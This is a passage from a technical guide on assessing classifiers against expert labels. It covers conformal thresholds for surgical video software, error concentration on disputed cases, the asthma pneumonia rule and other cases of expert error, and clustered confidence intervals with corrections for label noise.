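This is a form of conformal calibration, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended from simple errors to other kinds of loss. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that such guarantees hold regardless of the model's quality. But they require new cases to resemble the calibration cases.

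In cross-validation on the training videos, the main version of the software falsely confirmed 9.9% of insufficient videos, which matched the intended rate. But the rate was 21% for disputed videos and 6% for clear ones. Disputed videos made up about a quarter of the insufficient videos but accounted for 28 of the 49 errors.

### The reason in terms of votes

Xiang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The number of experts in the pool who would pass a video depends only on the video, and the three raters are drawn at random from the pool. The table shows the results for videos with different levels of support in a pool of 20, where a video passes if at least two of the three raters pass it.

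| Experts who would pass the video | Labelled sufficient | Disputed | Clear | Disputed share of insufficient labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 2% | 27% | 72% | 27% |
| 6 of 20 | 20% | 48% | 32% | 60% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 39% | 11% | 79% |
| 16 of 20 | 91% | 8% | 0.4% | 96% |

As support rises, a video becomes more likely to be labeled sufficient. Its overall chance of being disputed rises and then falls. But if it is labeled insufficient, the chance that the label was disputed keeps rising as support rises.

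Suppose the software may falsely confirm up to 10% of insufficient videos and should confirm as many sufficient ones as possible. Confirming videos that 16 of 20 experts would pass gives about ten correct confirmations for each false one, compared with one correct confirmation for each false one when 10 of 20 would pass. The best plan is therefore to confirm the videos with the most support first and work down until the software reaches the 10% limit. The few insufficient videos with the most support are almost all disputed, so this plan also makes as many of the false confirmations as possible fall on disputed videos.

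The first theorem is that, among all rules with the same overall rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also falsely confirms the largest number of disputed ones. Its false confirmation rate is at least the overall rate on disputed videos and at most the overall rate on clear ones.

The second theorem covers imperfect software, whose score is assumed to be an increasing function of the experts' support plus normally distributed noise. As the noise shrinks and the threshold moves to keep the overall rate fixed, the software confirms at least as many sufficient videos, at least as many disputed ones, and no more clear ones. This is because anyone with a precise score could imitate a noisy one by adding noise, so the precise score must be at least as good at picking out sufficient videos and, by the same argument, disputed ones.

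Xiang and colleagues fitted this model to the training votes. With very noisy software, every group of videos has an error rate of 10%. With software that predicts exactly how many experts would pass each video, the rate is 30% for disputed videos and about 2% for clear ones.

### The arithmetic of a fixed allowance

Part of this follows from arithmetic alone. If π is the disputed share of insufficient videos, then

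overall rate = π × disputed rate + (1 − π) × clear rate

If 270 of 1,000 insufficient videos are disputed and 730 are clear, an overall false confirmation rate of 0.10 allows 100 false confirmations. If the rate on clear videos is 0.06, they account for 44 of the 100, and disputed videos account for the other 56, a rate of 0.21. If a better version of the software halves the clear rate to 0.03 and the developers loosen the threshold until the total is back at 100, clear videos account for 22 and disputed videos for 78, a rate of 0.29. With the total fixed at 100, each percentage point taken off the clear rate adds 2.7 points to the disputed rate.

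The better software does damage when developers use its improvement to confirm more videos under the same overall limit, even though it is no worse at recognising anything. If they instead hold the disputed rate constant, then in the same model, reducing noise in the score never lowers the share of sufficient videos that the software confirms.

### Evidence that better recognisers do worse

In the training data, errors are clearly concentrated on disputed videos. The evidence that this concentration grows with accuracy is weaker. Across 11 versions of the software, more accurate versions tended to have a higher disputed error rate (rank correlation 0.89). But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92, and all 11 versions were trained and evaluated on the same videos. On the test videos, the less accurate of two versions made more disputed errors, 12 against 8. This does not contradict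 the second theorem, which compares a score with noisier copies of itself, because two separately designed programs need not be related in that way.

The model also simplifies how the panels worked. An automated system allocated the raters, but Alapatt and colleagues do not describe the allocation as random. Xiang and colleagues show that the theorems also hold for a fixed panel whose members differ in strictness, but not for random panels of such members.

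Errors gather on disputed cases outside surgery too. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers judged whether each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments was sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the task misclassified 30% to 45% of the comments the annotators disagreed on, and 9% to 23% of those they agreed on.

The models erred in different directions. GPT-5.6 Terra called 51% to 59% of the comments sexist that only one of three annotators had called sexist, which corresponds to confirming a disputed video. The smaller models erred most often on comments that two of three annotators had called sexist, by labelling them not sexist. An assessor should therefore report results separately for the two kinds of split.

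### Why not detect the disputed cases?

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues tried to predict which videos would divide the experts and applied a stricter threshold to those, but this lowered the share of sufficient videos the software could confirm within the disputed limit. Their predictor could barely tell disputed videos from sufficient ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. Bazaid and Zubiaga had similar trouble. Their best model separated split comments from unanimous ones with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for a simple baseline that used only word frequencies.

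In the table above, a video that 6 of 20 experts would pass can end up disputed, clear or sufficient depending on who sits on the panel. Nothing in the video determines which, so chance limits how well a classifier can predict the outcome.

Prediction can still be useful for other purposes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites 2019 work by Raghu and colleagues, who trained models to predict which medical cases experts would disagree on and used the predictions to send difficult cases for a second opinion. Choosing cases this way requires only a rough ranking by difficulty.

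### A threshold that protects each group

Xiang and colleagues instead use one threshold for all videos, chosen so that the limit holds in each group that matters. The rule uses the votes only to set the threshold, so nobody needs to know during an operation whether a video would be disputed. The method builds on *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test.

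The groups are all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and the insufficient videos from each of six camera vendors or countries with enough data. The rule also limits premature confirmations, in which the software confirms a sufficient video before the raters could see all three criteria. With a limit of 10% and a confidence of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Start with the strictest threshold, at which the software confirms almost nothing.
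2. For each group, count the n calibration videos in it and the N errors at this threshold.
3. Calculate the probability of N or fewer errors in n videos if the true error rate were exactly 10%.
4. If this probability is at most 10% for every group, accept the threshold, move to the next looser one and repeat from step 2.
5. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold accepted.

With 135 disputed videos, the rule allows at most 8 errors, or 5.9%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 8 or fewer errors would be 6.9%, and the chance of 9 or fewer would be 12.2%. The observed rate must therefore be well below 10% to give confidence that the true rate is below 10%. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, warns that a threshold tuned to give the target rate on a sample has a real chance of exceeding that rate in use.

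A group can also be too small to protect at all. Even with no errors, the probability in step 3 is 0.9ⁿ, which is 10.9% for 21 videos and 9.8% for 22. A group therefore needs at least 22 calibration cases. In general, for an error limit α and confidence 1 − δ, the minimum is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The same formula appears in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). At 90% confidence, the minimum is 45 cases for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. If any protected group has fewer cases than the minimum, the software never confirms anything.

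These are counts of disputed cases, which made up 19% of the training videos. An assessor should expect to label about 115 videos to get 22 disputed cases, and about 1,200 to get 230, with three raters per video. A threshold based on the minimum count would also be very strict, since it allows no errors on disputed cases.

The protected rule changes two things at once, and Xiang and colleagues compared rules that change only one. The results below are from cross-validation of the main version of the software. "On time" means the software confirmed a sufficient video and did not do so too early.

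| What the rule limits to 10% | Disputed videos falsely confirmed | Sufficient videos confirmed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, on average (standard) | 20.7% | 33.2% |
| Overall rate, with 90% confidence | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| Each group's rate, on average | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| Each group's rate, with 90% confidence (protected rule) | 5.2% | 10.7% |

More confidence about the overall rate barely helps. Limiting each group separately removes most of the excess, while requiring confidence for each group has considerably greater drawbacks. Whether that requirement is worthwhile depends on how harmful an unlucky threshold would be. When the team repeated the calibration on resampled training videos, the third rule broke at least one limit in 32% of repetitions and the protected rule did so in 1.6%.

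Since the protected rule was allowed to fail in 10% of calibrations, it may be stricter than necessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to use the error allowance that some calibration methods leave unused, but the method is for limits that hold on average.

The software has to give up most of the sufficient videos to avoid the disputed ones, mainly because it is poor at telling the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.69.

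### The test on new videos

Xiang and colleagues fixed their code, thresholds and main questions before they downloaded the labels for the 300 test videos, and then ran the test once. They recorded digital fingerprints of the files, though no outside party timestamped them.

| | Standard rule | Protected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Clear videos falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 (9%) | 5 of 199 (3%) |
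| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Under the standard rule, the overall error rate was 10.5%, close to the target, but the rate on disputed videos was twice as high. Of the eight disputed videos the rule confirmed, five failed the "two and only two structures" criterion, which is the one most directly tied to cutting the wrong duct.

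The last row shows that about half of all confirmations under both rules were wrong by the panel's standard. This happened because there were almost four insufficient videos for every sufficient one, so limiting the share of insufficient videos that get a confirmation does not ensure that most confirmations are right. The team also tried to limit the share of wrong confirmations directly, but no threshold could guarantee keeping it to even 30%.

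The test is small, with only 39 disputed videos. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of eight or more errors would be 3.7%. This calculation treats the videos as independent, but videos from one hospital may resemble each other. When the team resampled whole countries, the 95% interval for the standard rule's error rate on disputed videos ran from 7% to 33%, which includes the 10% target. For the protected rule, the data are compatible with an error rate of up to 15% on these videos, so the team found no violation of the limit but did not establish that the rule stays within it.

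The team had expected 58 disputed videos, but the test set had a different mix of labels, with 16% of insufficient videos disputed instead of 27%, and 21% of all videos sufficient instead of 29%. If only these proportions changed, the limit for disputed videos would still hold, because it applies to the error rate within that group. But the test videos may also have been harder, or the raters more cautious, since Alapatt and colleagues report that the raters' average confidence was 0.64 on the training videos and 0.58 on the test videos.

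A check on the training videos was more reassuring. The team left each vendor and country out of the calibration in turn, then tested both rules on the omitted group. The protected rule falsely confirmed about 5% of disputed videos in the omitted groups, compared with 21% for the standard rule.

None of these results measure patient outcomes. The dataset does not record bile duct injuries, and at the rates Cosma and colleagues give, 1,000 operations would include only two to four major injuries. Their review found no study of AI in this operation that had shown fewer injuries or any other benefit to patients. The SAGES videos also exclude operations in which the surgeon changed plan because conditions were unsafe, so some of the hardest cases are missing.

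### Agreeing with the profession instead of three raters

Xiang and colleagues discuss the objection that their argument may penalise software for being right. Suppose 14 of the 20 experts would pass a video. A random panel of three will still label it insufficient 20% of the time, and the case will nearly always be a disputed one. When it does, software that passes the video agrees with most of the experts, but the assessor records an error.

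The paper argues that a confirmation should survive an independent review, so it measures the error rate as how often the majority of an independent panel rejects a confirmation. It also argues that the concentration of errors on disputed videos does not depend on its fitted model. For every pattern of expert opinion that could have produced the observed votes, software given the exact level of expert support would have an error rate between 17% and 31% on disputed videos.

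The first answer is weaker than it looks, because a second panel might not agree with the panel that rejected the video. The second answer does not address the objection, because the objector accepts that these "errors" exist and doubts only that they are mistakes.

The third answer to this objection uses estimates from the fitted model. With software about as accurate as the paper's, 56% of the disputed videos that the standard rule confirms would also be rejected by most of the pool, and 57% would be rejected by a fresh panel. With ideal software, these figures fall to 23% and 39%. By these estimates, the objection holds for nearly half of such videos with today's software and for most of them with ideal software.

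Xiang and colleagues reply that even ideal software would override a substantial minority of experts, which they consider unacceptable before an irreversible cut. A hospital that agrees could require that a larger share of experts than a bare majority, such as 80%, would pass the video.

An assessor who wanted to match the majority of the profession could instead relax the threshold to allow for mistaken labels. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that a high-confidence threshold set with noisy labels can be stricter than necessary to limit true errors, and gives a correction. But such a correction depends on how often the labels are wrong, which the assessor cannot determine from three votes per video.

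### What three votes cannot show

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that with t yes-or-no votes per item, we can learn only the first t moments of the underlying distribution, even from an unlimited number of items. For three votes, these are the averages of p, p² and p³, where p is the share of experts who would pass a video.

Two very different situations can have the same three averages. Imagine two large collections of videos, judged by panels from a very large pool:

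- In collection A, experts split evenly on three quarters of the videos. One eighth of the videos would pass with every expert and one eighth with none.
- In collection B, a quarter of experts would pass each video in one half of the collection, and three quarters would pass each video in the other half.

In both collections, panels of three give 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes to 22%, 28%, 28% and 22% of the videos, respectively. But the profession is evenly divided on every video with one vote in A, whereas most experts would reject 75% of such videos in B. Confirming a video with one vote is therefore usually a mistake in B, but never clearly a mistake in A. An assessor could not tell which collection they had, however many three-person panels they used.

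The SAGES votes leave similar uncertainty. Under the fitted model, most experts would reject 77% of the disputed videos, but the votes are compatible with anything from 38% to 100%. The potential benefit of better software is also uncertain. If the software had an exact measure of the experts' support and kept the disputed rate to 10%, it could confirm somewhere between 51% and 95% of the sufficient training videos.

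Adding a fourth rater to each panel would distinguish the two imaginary collections, because panels of four would split evenly on 28% of the videos in A and 21% in B. An assessor who cannot use larger panels for every case could add raters for a random sample. The sample should include unanimous cases as well as split ones, since a small panel can agree by chance.

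## When the expert is wrong and the model is right

An assessor who scores a classifier against experts counts every disagreement as the classifier's error. But if there are two classes and one right answer, each disagreement means that exactly one side is wrong, and it may be the expert. The true number of errors is

classifier errors = disagreements − (expert wrong, classifier right) + (both wrong)

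Suppose a classifier and an expert panel disagree on 150 of 1,000 inputs, and the panel is wrong on 100. If all the panel's mistakes are among the disagreements, the classifier is wrong on 50 inputs. If the classifier shares all 100 mistakes, it is wrong on 250. So a disagreement rate of 15% is consistent with a classifier error rate anywhere from 5% to 25%. To narrow that range, someone has to check the experts' answers too, and the best way is usually to compare them with what happened later.

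### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a book in 1954. The studies give a clinician and a formula the same facts about a person and compare how often their predictions come true. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such comparisons and found that the formula almost always did as well as the human or better.

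A formula's typical advantage over an expert is modest. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

These comparisons measure how well experts and formulas combine a given set of facts, but experts often have facts that the formula lacks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised study of student advising at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm didn't have.

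Human judgement can also make a good prediction worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a 2019 laboratory experiment on predictions about defendants. People who saw an algorithm's recommendations were more accurate than people who didn't, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

### Knee pain that the grades miss

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier research suggested that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

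American researchers tested this by training a neural network mainly to predict patients' reported pain, rather than only the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 among patients with the same network score.

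| | Radiologist's grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the racial gap in pain explained | 9% | 43% |
| Share of all variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |

The network's score also predicted later pain. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. An assessor who used the radiologists' grades as the reference standard would have counted the network's disagreements with them as errors, even though those disagreements contained information about the patients' pain.

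A radiologist who gives a painful knee a low grade may still be reading the X-ray correctly, but on a scale that leaves out whatever causes the pain. The researchers could not say which features the network used, and they had not tested it on an independent population. They calculated that using the network's score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%, but they had no data on whether the additional operations would help.

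### Doctors' errors in testing for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how doctors decide whether to test emergency patients for a blocked heart artery. Doctors can err by testing a patient who has no blockage or by not testing one who does. The data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital. Doctors ordered one of the main tests, a stress test or a catheterization, after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage.

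The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using only what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. They used the model to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might be misjudging, then looked at what happened to those groups instead of assuming that the model was right where it disagreed with the doctors.

Doctors were testing many patients who were predictably unlikely to benefit. Among tested patients, about 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk received treatment, compared with 55% of the highest tenth. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at about $90,000 per year of life gained, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

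Untested patients were harder to judge because they had no test results. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied 2,738 blockages among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, about ten times the 266 positive tests in the same part of the data. One reason for this implausibly high number was that doctors had seen electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the model had not been given. When the researchers added the ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, which suggests that the doctors had been right to discount some of the predicted risk in this group.

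They had still discounted too much. The team took three further steps to show this:

1. They counted deaths and major heart problems in the 30 days after the visit. Among the 0.9% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 8.3%. Common clinical rules call for considering a test at 2%.
2. They checked whether doctors had recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail to treat. Anyone suspected of heart trouble gets an ECG, so the team looked at high-risk patients who had not even had that. Their rate was still 4.3%.
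3. They compared shifts. Some emergency teams test more than others, and which team a patient meets depends largely on when the patient arrives. High-risk patients who came during the shifts that tested most had a death rate over the next year that was about 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third. For the average patient, the shift made no detectable difference.

There is good evidence that doctors missed some high-risk patients, but how many they missed is very uncertain. Estimates range from 16% to almost 100% of the number of patients tested now.

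The doctors' mistakes also followed a pattern. A model with 49 variables predicted their testing decisions best, while the best simple model of actual risk used 224. The doctors also gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. If most doctors share these habits, a larger panel will make the same mistakes with more confidence.

Experts in web design show the same weakness. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and counts which leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 experts to pick the winners of real tests. The experts agreed moderately well (kappa 0.53) but did no better than chance at picking the winners. Dooskin estimates that their 15 opinions were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Dooskin's company sells automated predictions of such tests, so it has an interest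 in this finding, but it has also published the experts' answers and its own model's poor results.

### The asthma rule

In a well-known project of the 1990s, patient outcomes matched a model's predictions better than doctors' expectations, yet the doctors were right to object to the model. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and found the same pattern with a newer method in the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died.

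According to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about the rule at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

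The records show how often patients died under the care they received. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how often they would die at home. The two rates can rank patients in opposite orders, as in these invented figures:

| | Deaths under usual care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with asthma | 6% | 25% |
| Pneumonia without asthma | 11% | 15% |

A model that learned the left column perfectly would send home the patients who most needed hospital care. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because it has the same left column. A check against later deaths would not reveal it either if the assessor took the deaths from the same records.

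The doctors relied on medical knowledge, because the records could not show what would have happened to people with asthma if they had been sent home. Their judgment was still the better guide to admissions. The project team chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network because they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural network for asthma too, but they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have learned to rate pregnant women as low risk because intensive care had given them good outcomes too.

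The newer model adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so doctors can inspect and edit each part. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, as it did for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains these patterns too.

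### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

Outcomes can also mislead because someone decided which ones to record. Suppose doctors biopsy the 100 skin lesions they find suspicious out of 1,000. A classifier calls 20 of those harmless and 10 of the other 900 malignant. The biopsies can show whether the doctors raised 20 false alarms, but nothing in the records can show whether they missed 10 cancers. When the classifier and the doctors disagree, the data can prove the classifier right only if the doctors were the ones who suspected cancer. Loan records have the same gap, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

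A recorded outcome may itself be an expert's decision. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then received treatment, which was a cardiologist's choice. If cardiologists treat too readily, tests look more useful than they are. In this study, that bias would understate overtesting, but in another it could create a false result. Apart from deaths, the researchers could see later heart problems only in patients who returned to the same hospital system, so the true rates may have been higher.

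Dooskin's collection of A/B tests shows how much selection can matter even when each outcome comes from a randomised experiment. The new version of the page won 76% of the 337 tests with a recorded winner, but Dooskin cites a finding that only 10% to 20% of new designs win at companies with mature testing programmes. An agency compiled the collection, and agencies like to show their successes. A program that always picked the new version would be right 76% of the time without using any information about the pages. Dooskin also recalculated the statistics and found that 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference.

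An assessor who uses outcomes should therefore find out who received which treatment, whose outcomes are missing, and who decided what counted as an outcome. Outcomes are then a useful check on experts, and the Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors recommend this check for models that rely on expert judgement.

### Inputs that have no outcome

Counterfactual inputs have no observed outcomes. If an assessor deletes asthma from a patient's record, the real patient's outcome doesn't show whether the classifier or the experts are right, because they disagree about the effect of the deletion. The assessor has to look for indirect evidence.

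The assessor can look for real people who resemble the edited record and check what happened to them. Suppose the classifier puts an edited patient's risk at 30% and the experts put it at 10%. If 27 of 100 similar patients had the disease, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 36%, which is evidence against the experts' estimate. With only ten similar patients, the classifier's estimate implies three cases and the experts' implies one, so the result would be weak evidence. A single case is even weaker evidence, so it's best to group disagreements by type of edit. The asthma problem remains, because real patients with asthma also received different care. Some edited inputs are also so far from the data that there are no similar cases.

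**Experiments.** The owner of a website can publish the edited page and measure its effect with an A/B test. Nobody can change a patient's characteristics in the same way, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to get better data. But the comparison between emergency shifts used variation that already existed, and an assessor may find similar variation, such as doctors who differ in how readily they admit patients. This kind of evidence applies to groups of patients and requires large numbers.

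An established mechanism sometimes settles which way a prediction should move. The clinicians in Vallon and colleagues' survey, for example, expected a higher tumour stage to lower the chance of surviving prostate cancer. The assessor should ask what supports such a rule besides the panel's own opinion. It was also plausible that unexplained knee pain came from outside the knee, but the X-rays explained much more of it than the grades had suggested.

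A second panel of new experts can review the real pivot with more information, such as its full history or later scans, and similar real cases with their outcomes. They should see both answers without knowing which is the classifier's, so that loyalty to colleagues or trust in software doesn't sway them. Extra information helps only if the experts know what to look for in it. In the knee study, 22% of observations (each one knee at one point in time) also had MRI scans, which show far more than an X-ray. The racial gap in pain persisted even after the researchers adjusted for radiologists' readings of those scans.

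### Which disagreements to examine first

All this takes time, so an assessor with hundreds of disagreements needs an order of work. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, suggest asking whether the expert's opinion would change what anyone does. They define a quantity called boundary regret:

boundary regret = value of the best action after hearing the expert − value of keeping the model's action

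Both values are expected values, based on the probability of disease after hearing the expert. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of disease, and a radiologist's opinion raises it to 60%. If treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one alone are each worth 1 point, and mistakes are worth nothing, the best action based on the model alone is not to treat. After the radiologist's opinion, treating is worth 0.6 and not treating is worth 0.4, so the boundary regret is 0.2. If leaving a healthy patient alone is instead worth 5 points, not treating is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and treating is still worth 0.6. Not treating remains the best action, so the boundary regret is zero, although the radiologist's opinion is just as informative.

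Shah and colleagues estimated boundary regret for five radiologists and five findings on 500 chest X-rays. They looked at the 10% of cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most. Estimated boundary regret was zero in 11% of these cases when treatment made sense above a probability of one half, and in 97% when it made sense only above five sixths.

This helps to set priorities, but it does not show who is right. Shah and colleagues' reference standard was the majority of the other four radiologists, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as the truth. Nobody acts on a counterfactual input, so the assessor has to use the action that would follow if the input were real. The assessor can leave disagreements with zero boundary regret for later but should keep them, because another hospital may use a different threshold and they may still reveal a shortcut.

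### Sorting each disagreement

The assessor can then sort each disagreement into one of five groups by working down the table and stopping at the first verdict the evidence supports.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | The edit is impossible, contradicts itself or changed something it should not have | Reviewers reject the input without having seen either answer |
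| Open question | The question has more than one defensible answer | Experts with the same information and definitions still split, and can say what the split is about |
| Expert error | The classifier's answer is right for the planned use | An experiment, enough similar real cases with comparable care, independent knowledge of the mechanism, or a better-informed second panel that can name the mistake |
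| Model error | The experts' answer is right for the planned use | The same kinds of evidence, pointing the other way |
| Unresolved | There is a right answer, but the evidence doesn't settle it | A note of what has been checked and what would decide it |

The assessor should apply the same standard of proof to expert error and model error. Otherwise, blaming the classifier whenever the evidence is thin makes the experts right by definition, and letting the developers blame the experts whenever they can think of a reason means the classifier never fails. The assessor should write down what evidence would count before collecting it. The assessor should also check a random sample of inputs on which the classifier and the experts agreed, since they may both be wrong.

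Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with pneumonia. In an invented example, a 70-year-old with both conditions has a predicted risk of 8%. The hospital admits patients above 9%, so the model would send this one home. When an assessor deletes the lung disease from the record, the predicted risk rises to 10%, and the model would admit the patient. All five doctors on the panel would instead admit the original patient and send the edited one home.

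Reviewers who have not seen these answers first check the edit. They notice that the record still lists two diseases besides pneumonia, although only one is left. This matters because Caruana and colleagues' model uses the number of diseases as a feature. The reviewers also decide that the blood oxygen level is plausible without lung disease. The assessor corrects the count, which makes the input valid and hardly changes the prediction.

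The doctors agree with each other, and "needs admission" is defined as a risk of death at home above 9%, so this isn't an open question either. Their disagreement with the model would also change what happens to a real patient like this one, so it is worth pursuing.

The assessor then looks at similar real patients and finds that those with chronic lung disease died less often, as the model predicts. That would point to expert error if all the patients had received the same care. But the 46 features in the data include no treatments, and those with lung disease may have received more care and received it sooner. This explanation is plausible and would support the doctors, but nobody has yet shown that it accounts for the pattern, so model error isn't established either.

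Comparing doctors or shifts that admit many patients with those that admit few could show whether the expert or the model is wrong. If patients with lung disease die more often under teams that admit few, sending them home is dangerous and the model is wrong. If the comparison includes enough patients to rule out a meaningful difference in death rates, that is evidence that the expert is wrong. Until someone makes that comparison, the assessor should record the case as unresolved, and the hospital should not let the model send these patients home.

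## Estimating, reporting and using the risk figure

In an invented example, a clinic wants software to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". An assessor draws 40 real messages as pivots and writes 10 edits of each, for instance changing "since this morning" to "for two years". Three nurses label every edit without seeing the classifier's answers, and their majority vote is the reference standard. The assessor counts all the edits, because counting only those that flip the classifier's answer would measure something else. The classifier disagrees with the nurses on 60 of the 400 edits, so the raw figure is 15%.

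### The interval around the raw figure

The usual interval for an error rate, given earlier for test accuracy, is unreliable for small samples. If a classifier had no disagreements on 20 edits, the interval would be 0% ± 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 items, such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval:

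[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 edits without a disagreement, this gives 0% to 16%. For the clinic's 60 in 400, it gives 11.8% to 18.8%.

The formula assumes that the edits are independent, but edits of one pivot share most of their words, so a classifier that misreads one is likely to misread others. Suppose the clinic's 60 disagreements fall like this:

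| Disagreements per pivot | Pivots | Disagreements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 to 7 | 8 | 44 |

The within-pivot correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between pivots. It would be about 0 if the disagreements were scattered at random, and 1 if the classifier got either all or none of each pivot's edits wrong. Here it is 0.3. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, adjusts for such clustering with a formula from survey statistics. With B edits per pivot,

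design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7

Dividing 400 by 3.7 gives an effective sample size of about 108. The Wilson interval at that size is 9.5% to 22.9%, almost twice as wide as before.

Anglin also recommends making a small correction for the number of clusters by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the critical value of the t distribution. For 40 pivots, which give 39 degrees of freedom, t is 2.02 and the interval becomes 9.3% to 23.2%. The correction matters more with fewer clusters. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, it raised the coverage of an interval closely related to the Wilson interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

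Clustering can have a much larger effect than in the clinic's case. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports repeated trials of language models playing games, and its intervals were typically about four times as wide when they allowed for clustering.

Labelling more edits of the same pivots adds little to the effective sample. With 20 edits of each of the original 40 pivots, the clinic would pay for 800 labels and get an effective sample of 119. With 80 pivots and 10 edits of each, the same 800 labels would give 216. With only the original 40 pivots, the effective sample could not exceed 40/0.3 = 133, however many edits were labelled.

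Testing new pivots is not always better than testing more edits of each one, because new pivots can be expensive. In *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write programs for designing mechanical parts. A program should still work after someone changes a dimension, so they tested each program with up to 16 edits. They compared 4 edits per program with 16 on a fixed budget. For one language model, using 16 edits raised the error of the estimated failure rate by 69%, because the budget then covered far fewer programs. For another, whose programs cost 16 times as much to generate, using 16 edits cut the error by 58%.

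### Correcting for the experts' mistakes

Suppose senior doctors with access to patients' records checked the nurses' majority label on 100 earlier edits and found it wrong on 8. The nurses' error rate, e, is then about 8%. With two classes, if m is the classifier's error rate and the two sides make mistakes independently, the disagreement rate D is

D = m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e

Solving for m gives

m = (D − e)/(1 − 2e) = (0.15 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.16) = 8.3%

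By this estimate, about half of the 60 disagreements are the nurses' mistakes.

This is a special case of a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The general form allows two error rates for the experts. If they are wrong on a share a of the inputs that the classifier gets right, and on a share b of those it gets wrong, then

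m = (D − a)/(1 − a − b)

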